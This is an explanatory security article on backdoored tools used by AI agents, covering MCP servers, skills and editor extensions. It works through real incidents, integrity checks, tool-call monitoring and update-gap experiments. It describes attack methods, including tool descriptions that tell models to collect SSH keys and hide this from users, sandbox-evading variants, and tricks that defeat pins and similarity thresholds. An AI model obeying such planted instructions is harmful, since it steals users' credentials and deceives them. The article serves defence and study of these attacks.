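# Backdoors in the tools AI agents use: code integrity checks and monitoring of tool calls

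## How agents call tools and what a backdoor in a tool is

An AI agent is a language model in a program loop that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as one that sends an email, reads a file or queries a database. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a request for a tool, the program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A backdoor in a tool is hidden functionality that acts against the user while the tool still does its advertised job. For example, an email tool with a backdoor might deliver the email but also send a copy to someone the user doesn't know.

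Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic. Anyone can publish an MCP tool, and *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 177,000 community-contributed ones. Agents also use skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports over 934,000 skill entries on a single platform.

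### One call, from request to reply

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other firms' software, publishes an MCP tool server with 24 tools. A tool server is a process that runs one or more tools and answers the agent's calls to them. To set up Postmark's server, the user pastes a few lines into the configuration of an agent application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. The lines contain a default sender address, an API token (a secret string that lets its holder send mail from the user's Postmark account), and a command that downloads and starts Postmark's package.

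The application launches the server as a subprocess, a child program on the same machine. The two exchange lines of text over the subprocess's standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies. The application first asks the server for its list of tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the main parts of a tool definition are a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. The application puts these definitions into the model's context, and they are the only information the model has about the tools when it picks one.

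Suppose the user now types the example request from Postmark's documentation, which is to send recipient@example.com a "Meeting Reminder" about tomorrow's team meeting.

1. The model produces a call, with the tool's name, `sendEmail`, and the inputs `to`, `subject` and `textBody`.
2. The application may show the call to the user for approval. It then writes a `tools/call` message with the same name and inputs to the server's standard input.
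3. The server's code runs. It takes the API token from its environment and contacts Postmark's service over HTTPS.
4. Postmark's service accepts the email and answers the server.
5. The server writes a short text reply with a success message, a message ID, the recipient and the subject.
6. The application adds this reply to the model's context, and the model tells the user that the email has gone out.

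The only parts of this process that enter the model's context are the tool's definition, the inputs the model wrote, and the reply. The context doesn't include the code that ran in step 3, the files it opened, or the addresses it contacted. That code also generates the text of the reply, so if it returns a success message after sending two emails, or none, the model has no way to tell.

The approval in step 2 offers limited protection. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. But as Kan and colleagues point out, this confirmation authorizes the call without examining the code. A user who approves an email to one address has no assurance that the code will send it only there.

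Some tool servers run on somebody else's computer. The application sends them the same `tools/call` message over the network, and step 3 happens there. In July the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision that makes each request self-contained. Any of a provider's server instances can then handle it, so two consecutive calls may reach different machines.

A local server, by contrast, runs with the same privileges as the application that launched it, unless a sandbox restricts it. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, applications should warn users of this. Hu and colleagues explain that a tool inherits these privileges, so it can reach the file system, including the agent's stored memory, its document collection and the user's credentials, which people commonly keep in a file named `.env`. The tool typically doesn't have access to the conversation.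 It gets the user's prompt and the record of earlier calls only if the model passes them along as inputs. For example, an email tool may receive three short fields from the model and still be able to read every file that the user can read.

Postmark assures users that the API token stays in their local environment and never goes to an AI provider. But the tool's code needs the token to send anything, so a backdoor in that code has the token too.

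### What counts as a backdoor

Hu and colleagues distinguish standalone malicious tools, which contain only a malicious function, from Trojan tools, in which they embedded such a function in a real working tool. Only a Trojan tool has a backdoor in the sense defined above. The paper lists 13 things the hidden function might do. Some breach confidentiality, for example by sending the agent's memory to a remote address. Others damage integrity, by deleting files or planting false records in the agent's knowledge base, or availability, by encrypting files or taking over the processor. Hu and colleagues also contrast malicious tools with traditional malware, which they say breaks in through software vulnerabilities, whereas a malicious tool runs because the agent selected it. This slightly overstates the difference, since Trojan horses have always relied on people running them willingly, but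 it explains why a defence that looks for break-ins will not detect a malicious tool.

A backdoor of this kind is simple to build. One of Kan and colleagues' test tools tidies Markdown, a plain-text formatting language. The version with the backdoor runs the original tidying routine, saves the result, attempts the hidden action inside an error handler, and then returns the result. If the hidden action fails, the handler suppresses the error and the user still gets clean text, so the failed attempt causes no visible malfunction.

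A trigger is the condition under which a backdoor acts, such as a date, an input or a number of calls. An email tool might copy only messages that contain the word "invoice", or start copying at its hundredth call. Not every backdoor has a trigger. The main version that Kan and colleagues built acts on every ordinary call. They also built one variant that waits for particular inputs and another that does nothing if it detects that it is running in their test sandbox. A trigger makes the attacker miss some opportunities, but anyone who tests the tool without meeting the condition sees only normal behavior.

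In 2025, a malicious package called postmark-mcp, which imitated Postmark's server, sent stray copies of emails this way. Two other kinds of attack could produce the same stray copy, but different checks catch them.

One way to plant a backdoor in a tool is to put malicious instructions in its description. For example, an email tool's code is harmless, but its description includes an instruction to add an "archive" address to the blind-copy field of every message. When the model follows the instruction, the address appears in plain text in both the description and the call's inputs.

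The other is a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces. Someone with influence over training could teach a model to add the address whenever a certain phrase is in the request. The extra address would again appear in the call's inputs, but no text in the context would account for it, and anyone inspecting the tool would find nothing wrong.

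When the backdoor is in the tool's code, the tool's description contains nothing malicious and the agent's call lists only one recipient. The code adds a second address, which appears only in the code and in what the process sends.

### When the malicious content arrives, and how it acts

Kan and colleagues classify attacks through tools by delivery timing and execution path. Delivery timing is whether the attack's content is present at admission, when the application installs or enables the tool and grants it permission to run, or is added by a later update. Execution path is whether the tool's code does the harm directly or the model does it by following planted instructions.

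| | Acts through the tool's code | Acts through instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Present at admission** | A working tool that already contains a malicious function, such as the Trojan tools of Hu and colleagues | A tool description or skill that already contains malicious instructions |
| **Added by an update** | A harmless tool whose later release adds hidden code and keeps the same name, description and inputs | A harmless tool whose later description or output carries new instructions, often called a "rug pull" |

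Tools tend to be screened when they are first admitted, if at all, so a backdoor added later may escape notice. In the seven agent frameworks that Kan and colleagues examined, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a tool could keep the permissions a user had granted it after its code changed. They call this the tool update gap. Attackers have exploited the same weakness in ordinary software. In the XZ Utils case, a maintainer of a Linux compression library spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

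Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), servers should send a message when their list of tools changes, but an update that changes only a tool's code, not its definition, doesn't trigger this message. The message is also an unreliable warning about a malicious server, because the server itself sends it. With a remote tool, the user may not notice an update at all, because the operator can replace the code at any time without changing anything on the user's machine.

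A backdoor in a tool's code depends less on the model than instructions planted in the tool's description do. Planted instructions work only if the model treats them as part of its task, makes an additional call, and fills that call with the right content. A backdoor in the code needs only the call that the user wanted anyway, because the server is a complete program with its own access to files and the network, and the protocol does not limit it to one action per call. When `sendEmail` runs, the same process can send the email, read a key file and open a second connection, and the record still shows one call. This is a large part of why, in the experiments of Kan and colleagues, updated code reached the attacker's goal in nearly every task, while updated descriptions did so in about a fifth.

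The four cells can overlap. A skill may contain both scripts and instructions, and hidden code can write instructions into the tool's reply, so a single release can act by both paths.

### Where evidence can appear

A backdoor in a tool can leave evidence in the tool's code, in the sequence of calls, and in the files and network traffic of the tool's process. Kan and colleagues show all of these for one run of their Markdown tool. The record visible to the model contains one call and one correct reply. The code contains an extra step that places an order nobody requested with a test service, and the service's records contain that order.

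The bytes are the files of the release and its dependencies. Reviewers can inspect them before the tool does any harm, if they can work out what the code does. The bytes may be incomplete, because one behaviour Hu and colleagues list is downloading more code once the tool is running. The process's files and connections show what the tool did, but they show no sign of a backdoor whose trigger hasn't fired.

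The sequence of calls is the easiest evidence to collect. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a gateway between the agent and its tools to record the order of the calls and each tool's inputs and outputs, without access to prompts or the model's reasoning. The paper's example is a clinic's triage agent that normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then recommends a department. The log might show that the agent made the recommendation first, or that it followed the usual order but made a recommendation that makes no sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

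The notation of Liu and colleagues lets us state fairly precisely what such a log can reveal about a backdoor in a tool's code. They write $h_t$ for the agent's history before step $t$, which is the list of pairs $(a_i, o_i)$ from step 1 to step $t-1$. Each $a_i$ is an action, usually a tool call, and each $o_i$ is the response to it. The next action is $a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T})$, where $G$ is the goal, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A backdoor in a tool's code can affect this process only through the responses $o_i$. If the backdoored tool returns exactly what the clean tool would have returned, the history is the same, and so are the probabilities of every later call. No detector can then find the backdoor from the calls and responses alone, although a log with timestamps might show a suspiciously slow reply. The calls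 and responses carry evidence of the backdoor once it alters a response, or once something it changed on the machine, such as the agent's stored memory, affects what the agent does later.

The user of a remote tool has no access to its code or the process running it. Hu and colleagues note that static analysis, the examination of code without running it, is impossible for tools that developers offer only as a remote service. The user can see only the calls and replies, where a carefully designed backdoor is least visible.

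### Hashes, signatures and error rates

A hash is a fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. It has the same short length for every file, and it changes when any byte of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common procedure, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a user who has recorded the hash of an approved tool can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed.

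A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a release, the developer combines its hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge it. The check fails if an attacker swaps the file on a download site, but it succeeds if the attacker is the developer or has stolen the developer's key. Kan and colleagues likewise point out that a malicious update passes every check of its origin if the maintainer signed it.

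The false-positive rate of a detector that judges behaviour is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. If an agent system makes 10,000 harmless tool calls a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent raises 100 false alarms a day. If there are also five malicious calls and the detector catches them all, fewer than one alarm in twenty is real.

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so the false-positive rate depends on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of malicious cases caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives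 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose two malicious calls score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The malicious call scores higher in five of the six malicious-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. One that ranks 5 percent of harmless calls above every malicious call, and the rest below them all, has an AUROC of 0.95. On the system with 10,000 harmless calls a day, it would raise 500 false alarms before it caught a malicious call.

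## Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers documented attacks through npm packages, tool servers, skills and an editor extension. Most of the public reports come from security companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their descriptions of the malicious code are more reliable than their estimates of the harm, because other researchers with a copy of the package can check the descriptions. The estimates often start from download counts, which can overstate the number of victims because one person can download a package many times and many people never run the packages they download.

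### Harmless releases followed by a malicious one

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark kept the code of its official tool server in a public repository, and an outside developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that exposed the attack in September 2025, describes him as a software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects. A user who looked up the publisher would have found little to worry about.

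Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the blind-copy field of every email. The backdoor had no trigger, so the attacker received copies starting with the first email an agent sent through the new version.

The line added a field to the request that the tool was already going to send to Postmark, and Postmark's service delivered the extra copy. The tool therefore did not need to contact the attacker's server. A monitor that recorded only which addresses the process contacted would have shown nothing unusual, and the agent's own record would have contained a normal call and a normal reply. The extra recipient did appear in the email logs, where Koi advises users to look for it.

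Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because its behaviour had changed from earlier versions, and the company's researchers then examined the code. The developer did not answer when they contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing ones kept sending blind copies of emails until somebody removed them.

Koi estimated that the backdoor diverted 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but presents this as a guess. It assumed that about 20 percent of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool. Only the download figure is a measurement. Automated build systems can inflate it, and it leaves out people who installed the package in an earlier week, so the true number of diverted emails could be well above or below Koi's range.

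Attackers on skills.sh, a public registry of skills owned by the cloud company Vercel, also began with harmless releases. They cloned existing skills and published them under names that resembled the originals (typosquatting). Once the clones had many downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines), cloud and database credentials, and access tokens for code repositories, and to send them to the attackers along with details of the machine. Zenity Labs published its investigation in August 2026, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* summarizes it.

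Here the agent itself carried out the theft, by following the new instructions when it read the skill. This left more evidence in the agent's record than postmark-mcp did, because opening a key file and uploading its contents are the agent's own actions.

Zenity Labs counted more than 1.7 million installs for a single family of these skills, but could not determine how many people the attack had harmed. The figure counts installs rather than users, and may include installs from before the attackers changed the skills. Those earlier copies were harmless when installed and would have become dangerous only if the user updated them. The researchers also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but users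 who had installed one still had to delete it themselves.

Both attacks needed a new release to turn a harmless tool into a malicious one. Deadbugz, a tool server that the security company Pillar Security reported in August 2026, changed its own tool descriptions after three ordinary calls, without a new release. Someone who approved the server after trying each tool once could have approved descriptions that it would soon replace. An application that saved the approved descriptions and compared them with the current ones before each call would have detected the change.

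### A tool server planted by other malware

In the cases above, the user chose to install the tool or skill, but in the SANDWORM_MODE campaign of February 2026, malware added a tool server that the user had never heard of. The security company Socket described the campaign first. Raj (2026) then traced the infection step by step in *SANDWORM_MODE*, written for Endor Labs, which also sells software that scans packages. His main sample imitated supports-color, a popular npm package. Other packages in the campaign imitated claude-code, the package for Anthropic's coding agent.

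1. A developer who wants supports-color installs suport-color instead.
2. When a program loads the package, its main file loads a second file of 167 kilobytes. The code in that file is scrambled in three layers, which it decodes, decompresses and decrypts before running the result. An error handler hides any failure.
3. This first stage collects npm and GitHub tokens, secrets in environment variables and cryptocurrency keys. It also searches password managers if the developer has left their command-line programs logged in.
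4. The code waits before it does anything more. Automated sandboxes typically run a sample for 30 to 120 seconds, so their reports may end before the next stage begins.
5. The second stage decrypts and runs. Its modules send the stolen data to the attacker, spread the malware to other packages, and add the rogue tool server to the developer's coding assistants.

The module that adds the rogue server writes a script into a folder called `.dev-utils`, a name that suggests a developer utility. It then searches for the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf, and lists the script in each one alongside the servers the developer had set up. The assistant then treats the rogue server like any other.

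Every tool description on that server ends with the same planted instruction to read SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files, supposedly as preparation that the tool requires. The model is also told to pass what it finds in an input called `context` and not to mention this to the user. A log of the calls would therefore have contained private keys in plain text, in an input where nobody would expect them.

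Raj found that the rogue server only saved these keys to a file on the developer's own machine. Neither stage of the malware contained code to send that file anywhere. The attackers may have left the feature unfinished or planned to collect the file later. The theft that Raj could trace from start to finish used the ordinary malware. The tool server was an additional danger, but the attackers may never have gained anything from it.

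Endor Labs says its scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after they appeared on npm. They were easy to spot because each contained a large scrambled payload that decrypted and ran on loading, and the same author had published several look-alike packages within a short time. Comparing the copy with the real supports-color showed that the attackers had replaced the entire main file with a few lines. Version 1.0.1 of suport-color named the hidden file openly, but version 1.0.3 assembled the file's path while running, most likely to avoid scanners. Such quick detection protects only users who have a scanner between npm and their machines.

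The known malicious packages were no longer available on npm by the time Raj published his analysis, but their removal did not clean infected machines. The rogue server's entry stays in the assistants' configuration files even after the developer uninstalls the package. Another module changes the templates that Git, the version-control program, copies into each new repository, and those templates restore the malicious dependency whenever the developer commits or uploads code. With a stolen npm token, the malware could also publish infected versions of packages that the victim maintained, and many projects accept such minor updates automatically. The campaign could therefore reach people who had never downloaded the misspelled packages.

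### Altered copies of the Claude Code extension

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI based on Microsoft's VS Code, runs a marketplace for extensions, including one that brings Claude Code into the editor. On 29 October 2026 the marketplace delivered altered copies of this extension for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The extension is part of the agent's own software, not a tool the agent calls, but the altered copies reached users the same way a tool update would and ran with the same access to their files.

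OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes a package identical to the official one except for 66 lines of malicious code placed before the normal code in `extension.js`. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that these lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension's ordinary start-up routine. The malicious code could therefore run without the user opening Claude Code or an agent making a tool call.

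The code was designed to give the attacker long-term remote access through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another machine. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the computer accepts, tried to switch on the computer's SSH service, and opened an outgoing connection through which the attacker could connect back. Scripts that launched at startup retried this connection about once a minute. The code also sent the attacker the user's name, email address and details of the machine. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that these details included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or access keys. The code did not send their values, but the names alone would have helped the attacker choose which machines to break into first.

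On Macs, a programming mistake stopped the code from turning on SSH when it ran without administrator rights. The code first ran a system command to check whether SSH was off, and looked for the word "Off" in the output. Without those rights, the command returns only an error message that doesn't contain the word, so the code skipped turning SSH on. On Windows, Hall found that the equivalent step relied on a program that a standard installation doesn't include. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in on most machines. However, Hall adds that the planted key was ready to use on a Mac where the user had already enabled remote login.

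Early reports disagreed about which marketplace had carried the altered copies. OpenSourceMalware said they were on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's public extension registry. Help Net Security first reported the same, then added an update in which another researcher disputed it. Hall and Cursor both said the copies were on Cursor's marketplace. The confusion is understandable because Microsoft's terms keep editors like Cursor from using Microsoft's marketplace, so they rely on Open VSX for their extensions, and a bad copy in one marketplace could easily have come from the other.

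Cursor later investigated and explained in an incident report that the attacker had placed the copies "directly on the cache" that served its marketplace, a passage quoted in Rojas (2026), *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates the report to 13 November. A cache stores files for quick delivery. By writing to it, the attacker could replace what users received without touching Anthropic's account or the original package on Open VSX. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which also draws on the incident report, states that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension was compromised.

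Statements from the other companies fit this account. Anthropic said its systems and employees' laptops had not been breached, according to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*. Microsoft analysed the malicious code on 30 October and knew of no malicious copy in its marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Hall mentions that version 2.1.313 also disappeared from those two registries, but that could have been a precaution and is weak evidence that the copies there were malicious.

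Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 as affected, and its revised notice added 2.1.312, so anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infection. Version 2.1.314 is clean. Cursor also published SHA-256 hashes of the altered Mac and Windows packages. These identify a bad copy more reliably than a version number, since a genuine release may have the same number as an altered one.

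The attack began when Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, most of them from 2025. Some of the records contained passwords or access keys in readable form, which the attacker used to get into several of Cursor's internal services. TecnoAndroid reports that Cursor noticed the intrusion and revoked the Fireworks key, but by then the attacker also had a credential that could publish to the marketplace. Logs of agents' activity that are kept to catch attacks need protection too, because they can contain passwords and access keys.

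Phorion, Hall's company, makes security software for Macs and says it detected the backdoor. Cursor announced the incident on the day it happened. It removed the altered copies, shut down the whole marketplace, checked that the other extensions were intact, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. The attacker's hosting company took the server offline, which cut the connection from infected machines.

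Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected. This figure is better than the others because Cursor delivered the copies and could count who received them within a known period, although nobody outside the company appears to have verified it. It counts people who received the malicious extension, and the attacker probably could not log in to most of their machines. Uninstalling the extension left the start-up scripts and the planted key in place, so Cursor released separate clean-up scripts and advised users to replace any credentials accessible from the machine. Cursor's quick test for infection searches for the label `svc-telemetry` on the planted key. Hall recommends also checking the key's fingerprint, since a label is easy to change.

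### Evidence that could have exposed each case

Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name was useless against the altered extension because the publisher was real. He argued for watching behaviour instead, since a coding extension has no reason to plant SSH keys. That advice suits this attack but would be of little help with postmark-mcp, because an email tool that sends an email through Postmark is behaving as expected. The table shows where each attack left usable evidence. For the tools that started out harmless, the code contained evidence only from the malicious release onward, so a careful review of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have found nothing.

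| Case | Bytes | Calls and replies | Process activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **postmark-mcp** | One new line in version 1.0.16 | Nothing unusual | Normal destinations; the extra recipient appears only inside the request to Postmark and in the email logs |
| **Skills on skills.sh** | New instructions in a later version of the skill | The agent opens credential files and sends their contents out | Reads of credential files, then an upload to the attackers |
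| **Deadbugz** | Code that switches the descriptions, if the user can inspect the server | Tool descriptions that differ after the third call | Nothing from the switch itself; later activity depends on what the agent does with the new descriptions |
| **SANDWORM_MODE** | A large scrambled payload, and a new server in the assistants' configuration files | Private keys in the `context` input | Searches for credentials, a new script in `.dev-utils`, and uploads of stolen data |
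| **Claude Code extension** | 66 extra lines in `extension.js`, and a hash that differs from the genuine package's | Nothing, because the code ran before any call | A new key in the list of accepted SSH keys, new start-up scripts, and repeated connections to an unfamiliar server |

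## Checking that the code is the approved code: hashes, pins and signatures

The altered copies of the Claude Code extension had the right name and publisher, but their SHA-256 hashes differed from those of the genuine packages. Anyone who had recorded the genuine hash and compared it before installing would have noticed the difference. The same comparison works for any tool whose files the user can read. Pinning a tool means allowing only one named version or hash to run. A pin protects the user only if a program checks the tool against it.

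### From review to launch

Suppose a company has reviewed one release of an email tool and wants its employees' agents to run that release and no other.

1. The reviewer installs the release in an empty folder, together with the exact version of every package it depends on, and examines the contents.
2. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of each file and writes the hashes and file paths into a list. The hash of this list represents the whole folder, because a change to any file changes its line in the list.
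3. The company stores that hash, along with the command that starts the tool, in a place the tool can't write to.
4. Each time an agent application is about to start the tool, a launcher program hashes the files again in the same way.
5. If the new hash equals the stored one, the launcher starts the tool. Otherwise it refuses, and the changed release goes back to the reviewer.

A local tool server normally runs with the user's own privileges, so if the approval record in step 3 is stored in the user's home folder, any tool that has run once can rewrite it, much as the SANDWORM_MODE malware rewrote the configuration files of coding assistants. Storing the record under a separate account prevents tools from rewriting it.

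Another program could also replace a file in the short gap between steps 4 and 5. The launcher can prevent this by copying the files to a folder that other programs can't change, then hashing and running that copy.

The launcher should also refuse any tool that has no record. SANDWORM_MODE added a new tool server without changing the developer's existing ones, so a check that only looked for changes to known tools would have missed it.

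A match shows only that the files are the ones the reviewer approved, not that they are harmless. If a company had approved postmark-mcp 1.0.16 without noticing the extra line, the files would have matched at every launch and the backdoor would have kept running.

### What the hash has to cover

Kan and colleagues argue that an approval should apply to the exact code someone examined, not to the tool's identity. They propose hashing the tool's code and its resolved dependencies, the exact packages the installer chose. A tool might declare only that it needs version 2 or later of a library and leave the installer to pick a release, so the library can change while the tool's own files stay the same.

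Many tool servers are JavaScript or Python files run by an interpreter such as Node.js. An altered interpreter can do anything that a backdoor in the tool could do. An attacker who can edit the launch configuration doesn't need to change the tool either. They can set the environment variable `NODE_OPTIONS`, which can make Node.js load another file before the tool's own code.

| What the approval record covers | A change that still gets through |
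|---|---|
| The tool's name | Any new release, or another publisher's package with the same name |
| The version number | A different file under the same number |
| The description and input schema | Hidden code behind an unchanged definition |
| The tool's own files | A malicious release of a library the tool loads |
| The tool's files and resolved dependencies | A replaced interpreter, or a setting that loads an extra file |
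| All of the above, with the interpreter and launch configuration | Code that the tool downloads after it starts |

Distributors choose their version numbers, and even honest distributors sometimes reuse them. *PHP2Shell*, a guide from the security company Pentest-Tools.com to two serious flaws in the programming language PHP, warns that a Linux distribution may add the fix to its PHP package without changing the version number. The guide therefore tells administrators to rely on the distribution's advisory.

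The command that starts a tool can cause a similar problem if it downloads the package first, as Postmark's does. If the command doesn't name a version, the installer may fetch a newer release at a later launch, even though the configuration file hasn't changed.

The user of a remote tool has no files to hash. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin that pins a server's web address still relies on whatever the server returns, and that the operator can change the server's responses without a commit or a review. The application can at least hash the tool definitions it receives, which would catch a switch like the one in Deadbugz but not a change in the server's code.

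### What happens when an update inherits the old approval

Kan and colleagues tested what happens when nobody rechecks a tool's code after an update. They ran their attack, ETUDE ("Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution"), on Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In each run, a harmless tool first passed a code review that the researchers had added to the set-up. They then replaced the tool with a malicious release through the framework's own loading mechanism, for example by reloading the server in Codex CLI or relaunching the extension in Goose.

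The user asked for a Markdown text to be tidied. The new release did this and also carried out one of three attacks: sending a file of fake credentials to a test receiver, placing an order with a test service, or overwriting a research note. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they found its effect at the receiver, at the service or in the note, and they disregarded the model's own account of what it had done.

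The first experiment used one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran 100 tasks for each combination of seven frameworks and three attacks, for a total of 2,100 tasks. The attacks succeeded in 100 percent of tasks after rounding (99 percent in two of the 21 combinations), and the user received the correct text in 99.6 percent.

The paper's overall success rates are lower, at 97.6 percent for the attack and 95.9 percent for the user's task, because they include other models, which made more mistakes. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the credential theft and the Markdown tool and compared four model settings. The attack's success rate ranged from 80 to 100 percent across the frameworks. Averaging the combinations from the two experiments, with shared runs counted once, reproduces both overall figures, but the task figure matches only under a stricter measure that also checks the tool's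 input, its output and the number of calls.

The overall figures therefore appear to leave out a third experiment, in which the researchers tried the attack on a table statistics tool and a calendar file tool. In this experiment, the attack tended to fail when the tool failed. In 33 of the runs meant to overwrite the note, the model passed malformed data to the table tool, which stopped before doing the user's task or the attacker's.

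The permissions from before the update stayed in force. For example, Codex CLI reused its saved workspace trust and permission rules, and Pi reused its workspace trust. Some frameworks also required confirmation of individual calls, which the test program gave.

These percentages describe what happens after an application has adopted a malicious update, not how often that occurs. The researchers wrote the tools, triggered the updates themselves, and chose permission settings that were not always the products' defaults. We can still learn about the frameworks from the result, because a strict hash check at launch would have stopped all of these updates. It would also have stopped every harmless update until somebody approved it, a drawback that Kan and colleagues examined next.

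### Whether small updates can skip the review

Reviewing every release takes time, so a company might want to let minor changes through automatically. SHA-256 can't distinguish minor changes from major ones, because changing even one byte produces an unrelated hash. Kan and colleagues used TLSH, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, and measured the distance $d$ between fingerprints. The rule they tested allows an update if $d$ is below a threshold $t$ set in advance and blocks it otherwise.

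They compared 40 legitimate updates of their test tool with the three malicious ones. Half of the legitimate updates were small edits, and the other half added features such as text statistics or caching. The legitimate updates had distances from 1 to 221, with all the feature additions at 173 or more. The malicious updates had distances of 145 (the unwanted order), 156 (the stolen credentials) and 233 (the overwritten note).

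| Threshold $t$ | Malicious updates blocked | Legitimate updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

The lower threshold blocked 22 legitimate updates, including every feature addition. A threshold in between wouldn't solve the problem, because blocking the unwanted order requires a threshold of 145 or less and allowing all the feature additions requires one above 221.

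Three malicious updates to one 808-byte file are a small sample, so the numbers are uncertain, but the test probably made the defence look more effective than it is. An attacker who knows about the threshold can write a smaller backdoor. Kan and colleagues added a hidden action to one file of GitHub's official MCP server, changing it by a distance of only 3, and the tested functions still returned their normal results. Between two real releases of that server, 16 of the 17 changed files changed by distances of 1 to 14, so the malicious change would have looked like ordinary maintenance.

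Legitimate updates can also be large. One of eight past updates to MCP servers from Amazon's cloud division had a distance of at least 233, so a threshold high enough to allow it would also have allowed all three malicious updates.

The distance measures how much of a file changed, but the harm depends on what the changed part does. The postmark-mcp backdoor took one line, while a developer who reorganizes a file may change most of its lines without affecting its behaviour. Telling a backdoor from a harmless change requires reading the code or running it, and Kan and colleagues also tested automated code review and sandboxed runs for this purpose.

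### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody compared with the code

Even a correct pin fails if the agent never checks that the code it installed matches the hash. Coding agents get plugins, which can bundle skills and tool servers, from online marketplaces. A marketplace's catalogue lists each plugin's Git repository and can pin the plugin to one commit, an exact snapshot of the repository identified by a 40-character hash. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that, according to GitHub's documentation, later branch changes cannot affect a plugin installed this way in GitHub's Copilot agent.

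In May 2026 the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned commit but did not check which commit they received. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, describes the resulting attack. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing the plugin or by taking over somebody else's account. The attack works as follows in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot.

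1. The marketplace reviews a harmless commit and pins its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch (a named line of development) whose name is that same 40-character string. They put malicious code on the branch and make it the repository's default.
3. The agent downloads the repository and runs the command `git checkout` with the pinned hash. Since the string is now both a branch name and a commit hash, Git chooses the branch.
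4. The attacker's code ends up on the user's disk, and the agent reports a successful installation of the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result. It fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for the commit it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead.

In both versions, the agents had skipped the comparison before launch. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that checks which commit is present after the checkout and stops unless it matches the pin.

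Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved a pin to a newly reviewed commit, the agent repeated the same unverified checkout. A plugin that had been harmless for months could therefore become malicious without the user clicking anything.

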